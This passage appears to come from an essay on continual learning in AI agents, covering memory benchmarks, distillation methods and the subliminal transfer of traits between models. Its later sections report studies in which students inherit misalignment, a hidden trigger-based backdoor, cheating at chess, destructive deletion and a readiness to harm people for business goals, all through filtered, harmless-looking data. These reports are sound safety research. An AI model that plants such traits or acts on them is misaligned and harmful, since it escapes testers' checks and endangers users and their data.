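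Memory has also improved scores in simulated office work. The benchmark in *MetaClaw* (2026) includes 30 simulated workdays with 346 questions, a consistent set of workplace rules and feedback on earlier answers. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models on it with several kinds of memory, and every kind scored higher than no memory. However, adding a separate memory system gave a lower score than the agent's built-in notes in 11 of 50 comparisons. An office whose agent already keeps decent notes may therefore gain little from buying a more elaborate memory system.

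Results from newer models suggest that experience saves time more reliably than it improves the final work. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, series of related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. A quarter of the way through, agents that had kept their earlier sessions led those starting afresh by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Faster work is valuable, but a lead that nearly disappears within half an hour is weak evidence that the agents had become better researchers.

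### No method suits every kind of change

The benefit of memory depends on how much later tasks have in common with earlier ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series of tasks so that partial solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier tasks would be useful in later ones. They compared these with ordinary series, where such reuse wasn't guaranteed. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they learned on the series built for reuse, but barely differed on the ordinary ones. On the ordinary series, and on tasks outside the series, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need to better balance learning new things with reliably reusing old ones.

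Continual Learning Bench shows a similar tension between retaining old material and adapting to new conditions. Asawa and colleagues separately measured each system's gain on the first problem after a change, which depends on what it has retained, and its gain on the problems that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most but was slower to adapt. GPT-5.4 with plain context adapted well but gained almost nothing from earlier material when conditions changed.

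A July 2026 paper, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), put methods that change text and methods that change weights through the same tests. It used one model with 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B, for its main comparison of eight methods:

- GEPA and ACE, which change the prompt.
- Ordinary fine-tuning, and a version with self-distillation that pulls the model towards its own earlier answers.
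- GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and SDPO, which combines learning from the model's own attempts with self-distillation.
- Cartridges, and a form of test-time training that resets after each input.

When the model learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, GEPA improved its financial accuracy by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Repeatedly rewriting the same prompt can therefore cause forgetting too. Fine-tuning with self-distillation was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting level. The comparison is a little unfair to GEPA, because a developer could save the financial prompt and switch back to it for financial questions, though only if the system could identify which prompt to use.

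The results were different when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-distillation, the best method in the previous test, did worse here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some new facts without the same loss on unchanged facts, and its best single improvement was the largest of any method that trained the weights.

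In a third test, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The reports contain only weak clues, so the model had to combine small patterns from several years of reports. GRPO did badly, probably because noisy rewards reinforced wrong answers, and GEPA and ACE didn't learn anything that helped with later years. Self-distillation and Cartridges did best, with accuracy of around 55% to 62%, compared with about 50% at the start. These differences are small, and fewer future years remained to test after each stage, so they are not very reliable.

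In the last test, an agent carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. ACE raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the small model's success from zero to 40.0%. It's unclear from these figures which method is better, because they used different models and only fine-tuning learned from a stronger agent. Success with either method was close to zero on ten-step chains.

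No method did best under every kind of change, so a system that learned on the job might need several methods and some way to choose between them. But the tests used only one small model, and each method's strengths could be quite different in a leading model.

### When notes are enough

Lenton and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between learning by storing notes and learning by updating weights. They gave agents a stream of 200 examples from 25 kinds of puzzle, and penalized them for wrong answers and for asking to see solved examples. They then tested the agents on new examples of the same kinds of puzzle and on kinds the agents had never seen.

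Notes could work well for familiar puzzles if someone told the agent what to write. When instructed to write, check, save and reuse a small program for each puzzle, GLM-5.3 Flash used 74% less of its budget than with its memory wiped. But no notes-based method measurably helped with unseen puzzles, even though all the puzzles drew on the same library of basic operations.

Training the weights did help. A model with 9 billion weights, trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 57% on familiar puzzles and 29% on unseen ones. Notes that GLM-5.3 Flash wrote for the same small model saved at most 34% on familiar puzzles and nothing measurable on unseen ones.

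This is good evidence that training can teach a general skill where notes fail, but the training depended on a stronger teacher, and attempts without one failed. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the agent software. Before training, the small model solved 18 of 100 unseen puzzles with that software and 31 in a simpler set-up without it. After training, it solved about 50 with the software. Most of these tests used fairly small models, and a stronger one might write more general notes, as the agent in *CLIN* seems to have done.

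All of these tests are much shorter than a job. Continual Learning Bench has between 12 and 120 problems in each series, Qin and colleagues used three to five, and the full MetaClaw benchmark covers only 44 simulated workdays. Most use tasks selected to share something worth learning, so they show whether an agent can use experience when it is relevant, but not how often that happens at work. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that its agents typically completed 5.3 percentage points more of their assignments when they received feedback and a second try. That figure measures the value of feedback and a second try more than that of memory.

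The gains are also hard to compare with human performance, because Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some parts of Continual Learning Bench. The benchmark's maximum score can be unrealistic too. On the database series, it requires answering all 40 questions without looking anything up, which would be nearly impossible even for someone who had memorized the database's layout. A gain of 25% may therefore be less disappointing than it sounds.

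Notes can probably do most of what is needed in jobs that mostly apply familiar skills to local facts and rules. The failures in these tests often came from fixable problems: poor instructions or software that didn't show the right note. The case for changing the weights is stronger for jobs that require getting better at a whole kind of problem. Lenton and colleagues' results on unseen puzzles support that case, but solving those puzzles is far from learning a new field of knowledge. None of these benchmarks tests Byrnes's prediction about learning linear algebra from textbooks in the context window.

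## How one model teaches another

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Lenton and colleagues used it to train a small model to imitate a stronger one. Distillation can transfer skills between models of different designs, from a model with useful context to the same model without it, and sometimes from a weak model to a stronger one. It works much less well when the two models reason differently or the teacher's outputs contain nothing new to the student.

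### What a teacher's probabilities contain

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how another network could acquire that knowledge. They treated knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network with different weights can learn.

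Suppose an office assistant has to choose between three budget codes for a roofer's invoice: building project, repairs and travel. The teacher gives them scores of 4, 2 and 0. A formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for option i, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

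From an ordinary label, the student would learn only that "building project" is right. The probabilities also show that "repairs" is a much more reasonable mistake than "travel". Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good model might very occasionally mistake for a garbage truck but almost never for a carrot. At temperature 1, the probabilities of wrong answers are often too small to affect training much. Raising the temperature increases their effect.

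The student uses the same temperature during training and minimises a form of the KL divergence:

loss = T² Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures. A student with scores of 4, 0 and 2 has the two wrong codes in the wrong order. It would have the same loss as the teacher on an ordinary label, because both give the right code a probability of 0.87. The loss above is 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2, so the softer probabilities correct the mix-up more strongly. When developers have the true labels, they often add a second loss term for them.

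In tests by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

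### Text, probabilities or graded attempts

Language models choose among tokens instead of budget codes, and a developer can distil them in three main ways.

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher has written. This requires no access to the teacher's probabilities, so companies can also use it to copy a rival's model. However, the student is trained only on the teacher's text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has had no training in how to recover and may make more. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that beginners get into.

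Another way is to train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible token at each position in that text. This provides more information per example, but the student is still being trained on the teacher's text.

On-policy distillation uses the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Training then minimises the reverse KL divergence:

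average over the student's tokens of [log q(token) − log p(token)]

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is log(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ 3.9. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens where its reasoning began to go wrong. The final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from the reasoning before it.

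Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but a right-or-wrong grade provides only about one bit of information for a whole answer, while the teacher in on-policy distillation provides feedback on every token. But the teacher can only grade what the student writes, so developers usually fine-tune the student on teacher-written text first to get it to sometimes produce the kind of answer they want.

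### How much computing it saves

The table compares these methods on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Thinking Machines Lab reports the Qwen results, which come from the Chinese team that makes the Qwen models. The others come from *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026). "Before" is the score after fine-tuning on teacher-written text, and the hours cover only the training after that.

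| Source | Student's weights | Method | Before (%) | After (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | 8 billion | Reinforcement learning | 55.0 | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| Qwen team | 8 billion | On-policy distillation | 55.0 | 74.4 | 1,800 |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 billion | On-policy distillation | 63.7 | 68.5 | 120 |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 billion | Lightning OPD | 63.7 | 69.9 | 30 |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | On-policy distillation | 56.7 | 65.4 | 72 |
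| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | Lightning OPD | 56.7 | 68.1 | 20 |

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Qwen experiment on a smaller scale and raised a student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates that reaching 70% by training on more teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether the text already existed. The estimate assumes more text would have kept raising the score at the same rate.

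Lightning OPD uses less compute because the teacher doesn't have to keep running during training. The student writes all its practice answers before this stage begins, the teacher scores them once, and the developer stores the scores. This works because the student changes only modestly during training, so its early answers stay close to what it would write later. Wu and colleagues also found that the same teacher should write the initial text and score the practice answers. Thinking Machines Lab had used different teachers for the two tasks.

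These savings are large, but the figures leave out the computing used to train the teacher. In another of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a student matched a teacher trained by reinforcement learning while using 50 to 100 times less computing than the teacher's training had. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to find a good strategy, and the student doesn't have to repeat that search. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the computing needed to spread a skill once one model has it, but not the computing needed for the first model to learn it.

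### When a better teacher doesn't help

A higher-scoring teacher can make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a student with 1.5 billion weights that had improved through reinforcement learning. When they distilled it from its own earlier version, it lost everything it had gained. They then tried a teacher from the same family with 7 billion weights. This teacher scored slightly higher than the student, but the student still fell back to the same level.

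The large teacher and the student's earlier version had learned from the same data in the same way, so they favoured much the same continuations at each token. The student copied those choices, and the teacher's better overall score made no difference. A teacher that had gone through further reinforcement learning did help, because it had learned something the student hadn't. Li and colleagues compared two teachers with similar scores and found that the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's taught it better.

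The teacher's feedback also becomes less reliable further into a long answer, where the student may have reached a point the teacher never would. This is a serious weakness for agents, whose transcripts can be very long.

### A model that teaches itself

In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher gets extra information, such as a worked example or a correction.

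With the correction about the supplier Hartley in context, the office assistant (the teacher) answers "building project" 95% of the time. Without it, the assistant (the student) gives that answer only 10% of the time. The reward for each answer is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. This is log(0.95 / 0.10) ≈ 2.3 for "building project" and log(0.05 / 0.90) ≈ −2.9 for the usual wrong answer, "office budget". As the student gets closer to the teacher, both rewards shrink towards zero and training has less effect. After training, the assistant can file Hartley's invoices correctly with an empty context window.

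Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) developed this into self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. For each question, only the teacher sees an expert's answer. The student writes its own attempt, and training moves it towards what the teacher would have written. Shenfeld's earlier work had found that a model forgets less when its answers stay close to the original model's, as they do with SDFT. On a test of using software tools, the model solved 42% of problems by itself and 100% when it saw an expert's answer. Its answers after seeing the expert's differed from its usual ones by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers.

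In the main test of forgetting, a model with 7 billion weights learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once it started on the next. With SDFT, it learned all three and kept them. Its scores on general tests also held up, although Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Indirect questions didn't ask about the new facts directly but required the model to use them, for example to name countries that needed humanitarian aid that year.

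| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| Right article supplied in context | 91 | 100 |

This is some of the best evidence that training can move knowledge from context into weights, because SDFT nearly matched a model that had the right article in its context. But the facts were new and didn't contradict anything the model had learned. Self-distillation did poorly on the changed Wikipedia facts in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, where the teacher was the model from the previous stage and pulled the student back towards its old answers.

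The benefit also depends on how well a model learns from context, because the teacher is no better than the student if the extra information doesn't help the model. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Some students picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

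Results are mixed for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one such model on medical questions with final answers but no worked reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that self-distillation made five reasoning models worse on long chains of reasoning.

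A teacher's extra information can also be something the student can't work out. AI Engineer's *Distillation*, a technical guide, describes a support assistant whose teacher is given the fact that a user's login token has expired. The student can't see this, so it may learn to diagnose expired tokens without checking. A hint to look at the logs would teach it a method it can use.

An agent can also repeat the process with its own experience. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent tried six tasks four times each, trained on what it had learned, and started again with an empty context. After five rounds, its average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. The tasks were the same in every round, so this shows that lessons can build up in the weights, but not that they help with new work.

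### Restoring lost skills from an old copy

A saved checkpoint can also serve as a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with 8 billion weights on its internal documents, mixed with some ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-knowledge score to 41%.

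A developer could alternate between the two kinds of training, teaching the model something new and then restoring what it had lost. This restores only the skills that the developer thinks to include in the practice. The practice prompts in the example covered general chat and instructions, so a skill they didn't exercise might not have recovered. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same approach on their own tasks and found that it restored only part of what fine-tuning had damaged.

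### A weak teacher and a stronger student

Researchers have two reasons to study weak teachers. Small models are cheaper to train, and people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are much more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to stand in for those human supervisors. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned a strong model on a weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measured

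performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap between them.

With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 (2019), GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to a human supervisor's job. Burns and colleagues also warned that their strong models had already read a great deal of competent human work in training, so skills beyond the human level might be harder to bring out.

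A student can beat its teacher because the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a student that starts at 60% can learn from a teacher at 70% and reach 75%. The teacher knows the task, while the student has a better general understanding and doesn't copy every mistake. Theoretical work suggests that the amount of teaching matters too. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Zeinalpour and Najafi studied simple linear models and proved that a student as powerful as its teacher beats it only when trained on a moderate number of the teacher's labels. The student learns too little from a small number of labels, and also learns the teacher's errors if there are too many.

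The most useful recent result for continual learning comes from Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. They ran reinforcement learning on a small model and then transferred only what the training had changed. For each token the student considers, the method calculates

shift = log(probability after the weak model's training) − log(probability before)

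If training raised a token's probability in the weak model from 10% to 30%, the shift is log 3 ≈ 1.1, and the strong model learns to use that token more often. If the probability didn't change, the shift is zero. The strong model therefore learns from the weak model's training without copying its general limitations.

One student with 7 billion weights started at 56.7% on AIME 2024, while its teacher scored 51.3%. Copying the teacher directly lowered the student's score to about 50%, but copying the shift raised it to 63.1%. A student with 4 billion weights improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. A smaller student went from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight chips. Feng and colleagues say another team needed at least a week on 32 chips to get a similar gain from direct reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the weak teacher, but developers can reuse one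 teacher's shift on many students.

AI agents have since done much better on Burns and colleagues' original problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it, using a weak model with 0.5 billion weights and a strong one with 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap in predicting chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in another five days, for about $18,000.

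Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it brought no significant improvement. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers. People supervising a model that knows more than they do wouldn't have such a server, so the 97% is better evidence of how fast agents can search for a method than of how well people could supervise a stronger model.

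### What limits transfer

A student model can be too small to learn well from a strong teacher. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that larger and more accurate image models sometimes produced worse students. AI Engineer describes a similar result for language models, in which QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower itself. One remedy is to distil in stages through models of decreasing size, which worked better than a single large step for at least one team. The only reliable way to choose a teacher may be to train a few students with different teachers and compare them.

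A student can't always match its teacher's probabilities token by token if the two models use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. If the teacher treats "invoice" as one token and the student splits it into "inv" and "oice", the teacher has no probability for "inv" that the student could match. Training on the teacher's text avoids the problem, because the student can split the text its own way, but this method loses the detailed feedback that makes on-policy distillation efficient.

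A student may also learn the teacher's style without its knowledge. Earlier research found that students trained to imitate commercial chatbots could match their persuasive style but got many more facts wrong. A quick look at the answers wouldn't reveal this, so a developer has to test the skill being taught separately. Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on.

Repeated training on model output can cause a gradual decline. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on its own answers, which should have changed nothing, but the model got worse at following instructions. A likely reason is that any batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in a batch of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Training on a batch without it would make the answer rarer, and the next batch would come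 from the changed model. On-policy distillation from a fixed teacher avoids this build-up because the student is always trained toward the same target. If each generation of models taught the next, however, the teacher would change too, and errors could build up again.

Adapters are hard to pass on for a different reason. Unlike a notes file, an adapter has its intended effect only alongside the weights it was trained with. When a developer replaces the main model, the office assistant's adapter doesn't work properly with the new one, even if its dimensions match. The developer has to train a new adapter on stored examples or distil the old assistant into its successor. Feng and colleagues' method could help, since it needs only the old model with and without its adapter, but they tested it on mathematics and not on a customer's habits.

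### Merging what separate copies have learned

Distillation can combine several teachers in one student. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified about 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and averaging their answers raised this to 61.1%. A single student trained on the averaged probabilities reached 60.8%, keeping about 86% of the improvement. All ten teachers had learned from the same data, so the experiment did not test whether distillation can combine what models learn from different data.

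To merge specialist models, developers now train separate versions of a model for fields such as mathematics and coding, then have each one grade the same student's attempts in its own field. The infrastructure company VESSL AI reports that in 2026 the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi both used on-policy distillation to combine several models into one. Feng and colleagues found that a student could also learn the shifts from several teachers one after another and accumulate the gains.

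These methods make Millidge's "hive mind" more plausible but are still far from achieving it. They rely on a developer to choose a few specialists, train them on suitable problems and test the result before release. Lessons from thousands of office assistants would vary in quality, and some would conflict. Suppose Hartley's invoices belong to the building project in one office and to repairs in another, and each assistant has learned its own office's rule. A student trained equally on both, with nothing in its context to identify the office, would give each answer about half the time, making it less accurate in each office than the assistant already there. Hartley's budget code would be better left in each office's notes.

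## Unwanted traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation can pass on more than the skill a developer wants to transfer. In 2025, researchers found that a student model could pick up a teacher's preferences, and even its harmful behaviour, from lists of numbers that seemed unrelated to either. They called this subliminal learning. Researchers later found that the effect was fragile in some settings, but also that traits could pass through correct answers to ordinary science questions. So checking the training data is not enough to show that a student is safe.

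### Learning to prefer owls from lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used a simple procedure:

1. They took a model and told it in its instructions that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher write lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything else.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. This was the student.
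5. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

In experiments with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the preference.

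Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless, but the student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

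The researchers searched the data for traces of the traits by reading many examples and by asking language models to classify them, but neither method worked reliably. The best evidence about what the number lists contained came from changing the student. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a message about owls that any model could read, the Qwen student should have been affected too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

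### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps traits pass from teacher to student. Suppose both use the two-weight model from earlier, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and start with the weights (0, 0). The teacher learns a trait, outputting 1 for the input (1, 0), and its weights become (1, 0). Its output for an unrelated input, (1, 1), also rises from 0 to 1.

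The student now trains only to copy the teacher's output for (1, 1). Its two weights rise equally, to (0.5, 0.5), so it outputs 0.5 for (1, 0), an input it never trained on, and has picked up half the trait. A student that started with weights (0, 2) would output 2 for (1, 1), and training would lower that to 1 by moving the weights to (−0.5, 1.5). Its output for (1, 0) would fall from 0 to −0.5, further from the trait.

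For a single output and one small step from a shared start, the general rule is

(student's step) · (teacher's change) = (step size) × (change in the teacher's output)²

The last term is how far training has moved the teacher's output on the student's data. A square can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If the teacher took a small step that reduced its error on some other task, the student's step can't increase the student's error on that task. Nothing passes if training hasn't changed the teacher's output on the student's data, as with the input (0, 1).

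The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher is still close to those weights, and that the student's step is small. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing about a long training run, and that a teacher that has moved too far from the starting weights can pass on less of what it learned.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over a full training run, using a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average,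 compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of steps, the student's gradients pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

### Where the effect disappears

Transfer is less predictable in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the animal experiments with adapters of different ranks. A Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, this rose to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter but only 10.3% with a rank-512 adapter. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

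It also depended on the instructions at the top of the context window. The rank-32 student had trained under a default instruction that identified it as Qwen, and without that instruction it named wolves only 12.9% of the time.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts a model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, which researchers call a steering vector. This shift changes what the model says about animals and, in ways specific to that model, which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers learns a similar shift, and with it the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Traits that a steering vector couldn't produce, such as a preference for giraffes,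 didn't pass either.

Like Nief and colleagues, they found no effect under full fine-tuning. They also found none under plain gradient descent, because a few very large gradients outweighed the small, steady push towards the trait. Adam scales down those large gradients, which lets the small push build up. These results limit how much the theorem can explain about language models. The theorem covers plain gradient descent on all the weights, and even there it guarantees only the direction of the student's movement, which may be too small to notice.

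Subliminal learning may therefore be a minor concern for companies that fine-tune all of a model's weights. But it appears with adapters, which continual learning is likely to use because they take less compute and memory to train. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on GPT-4.1 don't show whether full fine-tuning is safe.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a favourite animal. They again used adapters and students that shared their teacher's base model.

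| Trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to general instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French after a female name | Lists of numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Lists of numbers | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. It is the most worrying of the three for anyone testing a model, because the student behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger.

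The students in the backdoor and chess experiments trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token, not just its text. When the student trained on text alone, passing on the backdoor took 50 times as many lists, and the backdoor never appeared in more than 17% of answers to prompts with familiar female names. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve at counting letters, although direct training raised its score to 81%. These experiments show that complex traits can pass from teacher to student, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

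The counting result also suggests that steering vectors are only part of the explanation. A vector the researchers fitted directly to the counting task scored 48.8%, but it got nothing right for counts above 10, the highest count it was fitted on. The student got 11.1% of those higher counts right.

### Agents that delete too readily

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied habits that could do real damage. They trained a teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, on 150 tasks in which the right action was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless jobs, such as listing files or writing reports. The researchers threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "remove", "wipe" and "clean". Between 64 and 245 plans remained, depending on the run, whereas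 most demonstrations of subliminal learning use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

They trained students on the surviving plans and gave them 100 ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to delete, archive or flag a suspicious file. The students' first action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. An earlier abstract of the paper reported 100% against 5%, based on only 20 tasks. The 35.5% figure is an average of three training runs that varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

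Part of the increase came from a tendency to act immediately rather than a habit of deleting. All the fine-tuned students had learned to write short plans that acted immediately, and some of those actions happened to be destructive. Even students of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions, such as archiving, chose destruction first 6.9% of the time. Dang and colleagues then ran a second test in which agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. This test gives better evidence that the habit itself passed on, because the students of the deleting teacher destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the students of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model.

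A language model that checked the surviving plans for any hint of deletion removed one of 1,200, and transfer didn't fall. The earlier filter may have helped pass on the habit. In one run it removed every plan for 38 of the 60 harmless prompts, so the teacher's habit affected which prompts the student saw. Someone checking the remaining plans one at a time couldn't notice what was missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still passed to the student.

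The results were weaker in other conditions. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of cases, up from 16.2% before training, but one of its three runs ended below the starting level. When the teacher deleted things mainly after a trigger phrase, its students didn't inherit the rule. This seems to conflict with the French backdoor result, but this teacher had learned its rule less reliably and its students had much less data. Students also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete. An office assistant with this habit might delete a duplicate invoice that it should have archived, but would probably leave it alone if the manager had said to keep everything.

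### Traits that cross between model families

Number lists may fail to affect a different model because they contain very little that other models can interpret. Ordinary text contains more, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) provide detailed evidence. They made two versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, one more willing to risk harming people to reach a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve. They then trained smaller student models of different designs on these answers and tested them in scenarios where a manager must choose between a business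 goal and people's safety. The table shows how often the students avoided the harm.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Granite comes from a different company, IBM, so a shared starting point can't explain its results. With a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker, and Granite students hardly differed. The students' willingness to carry out openly harmful requests didn't consistently match their teachers', so a standard refusal test could easily miss the change.

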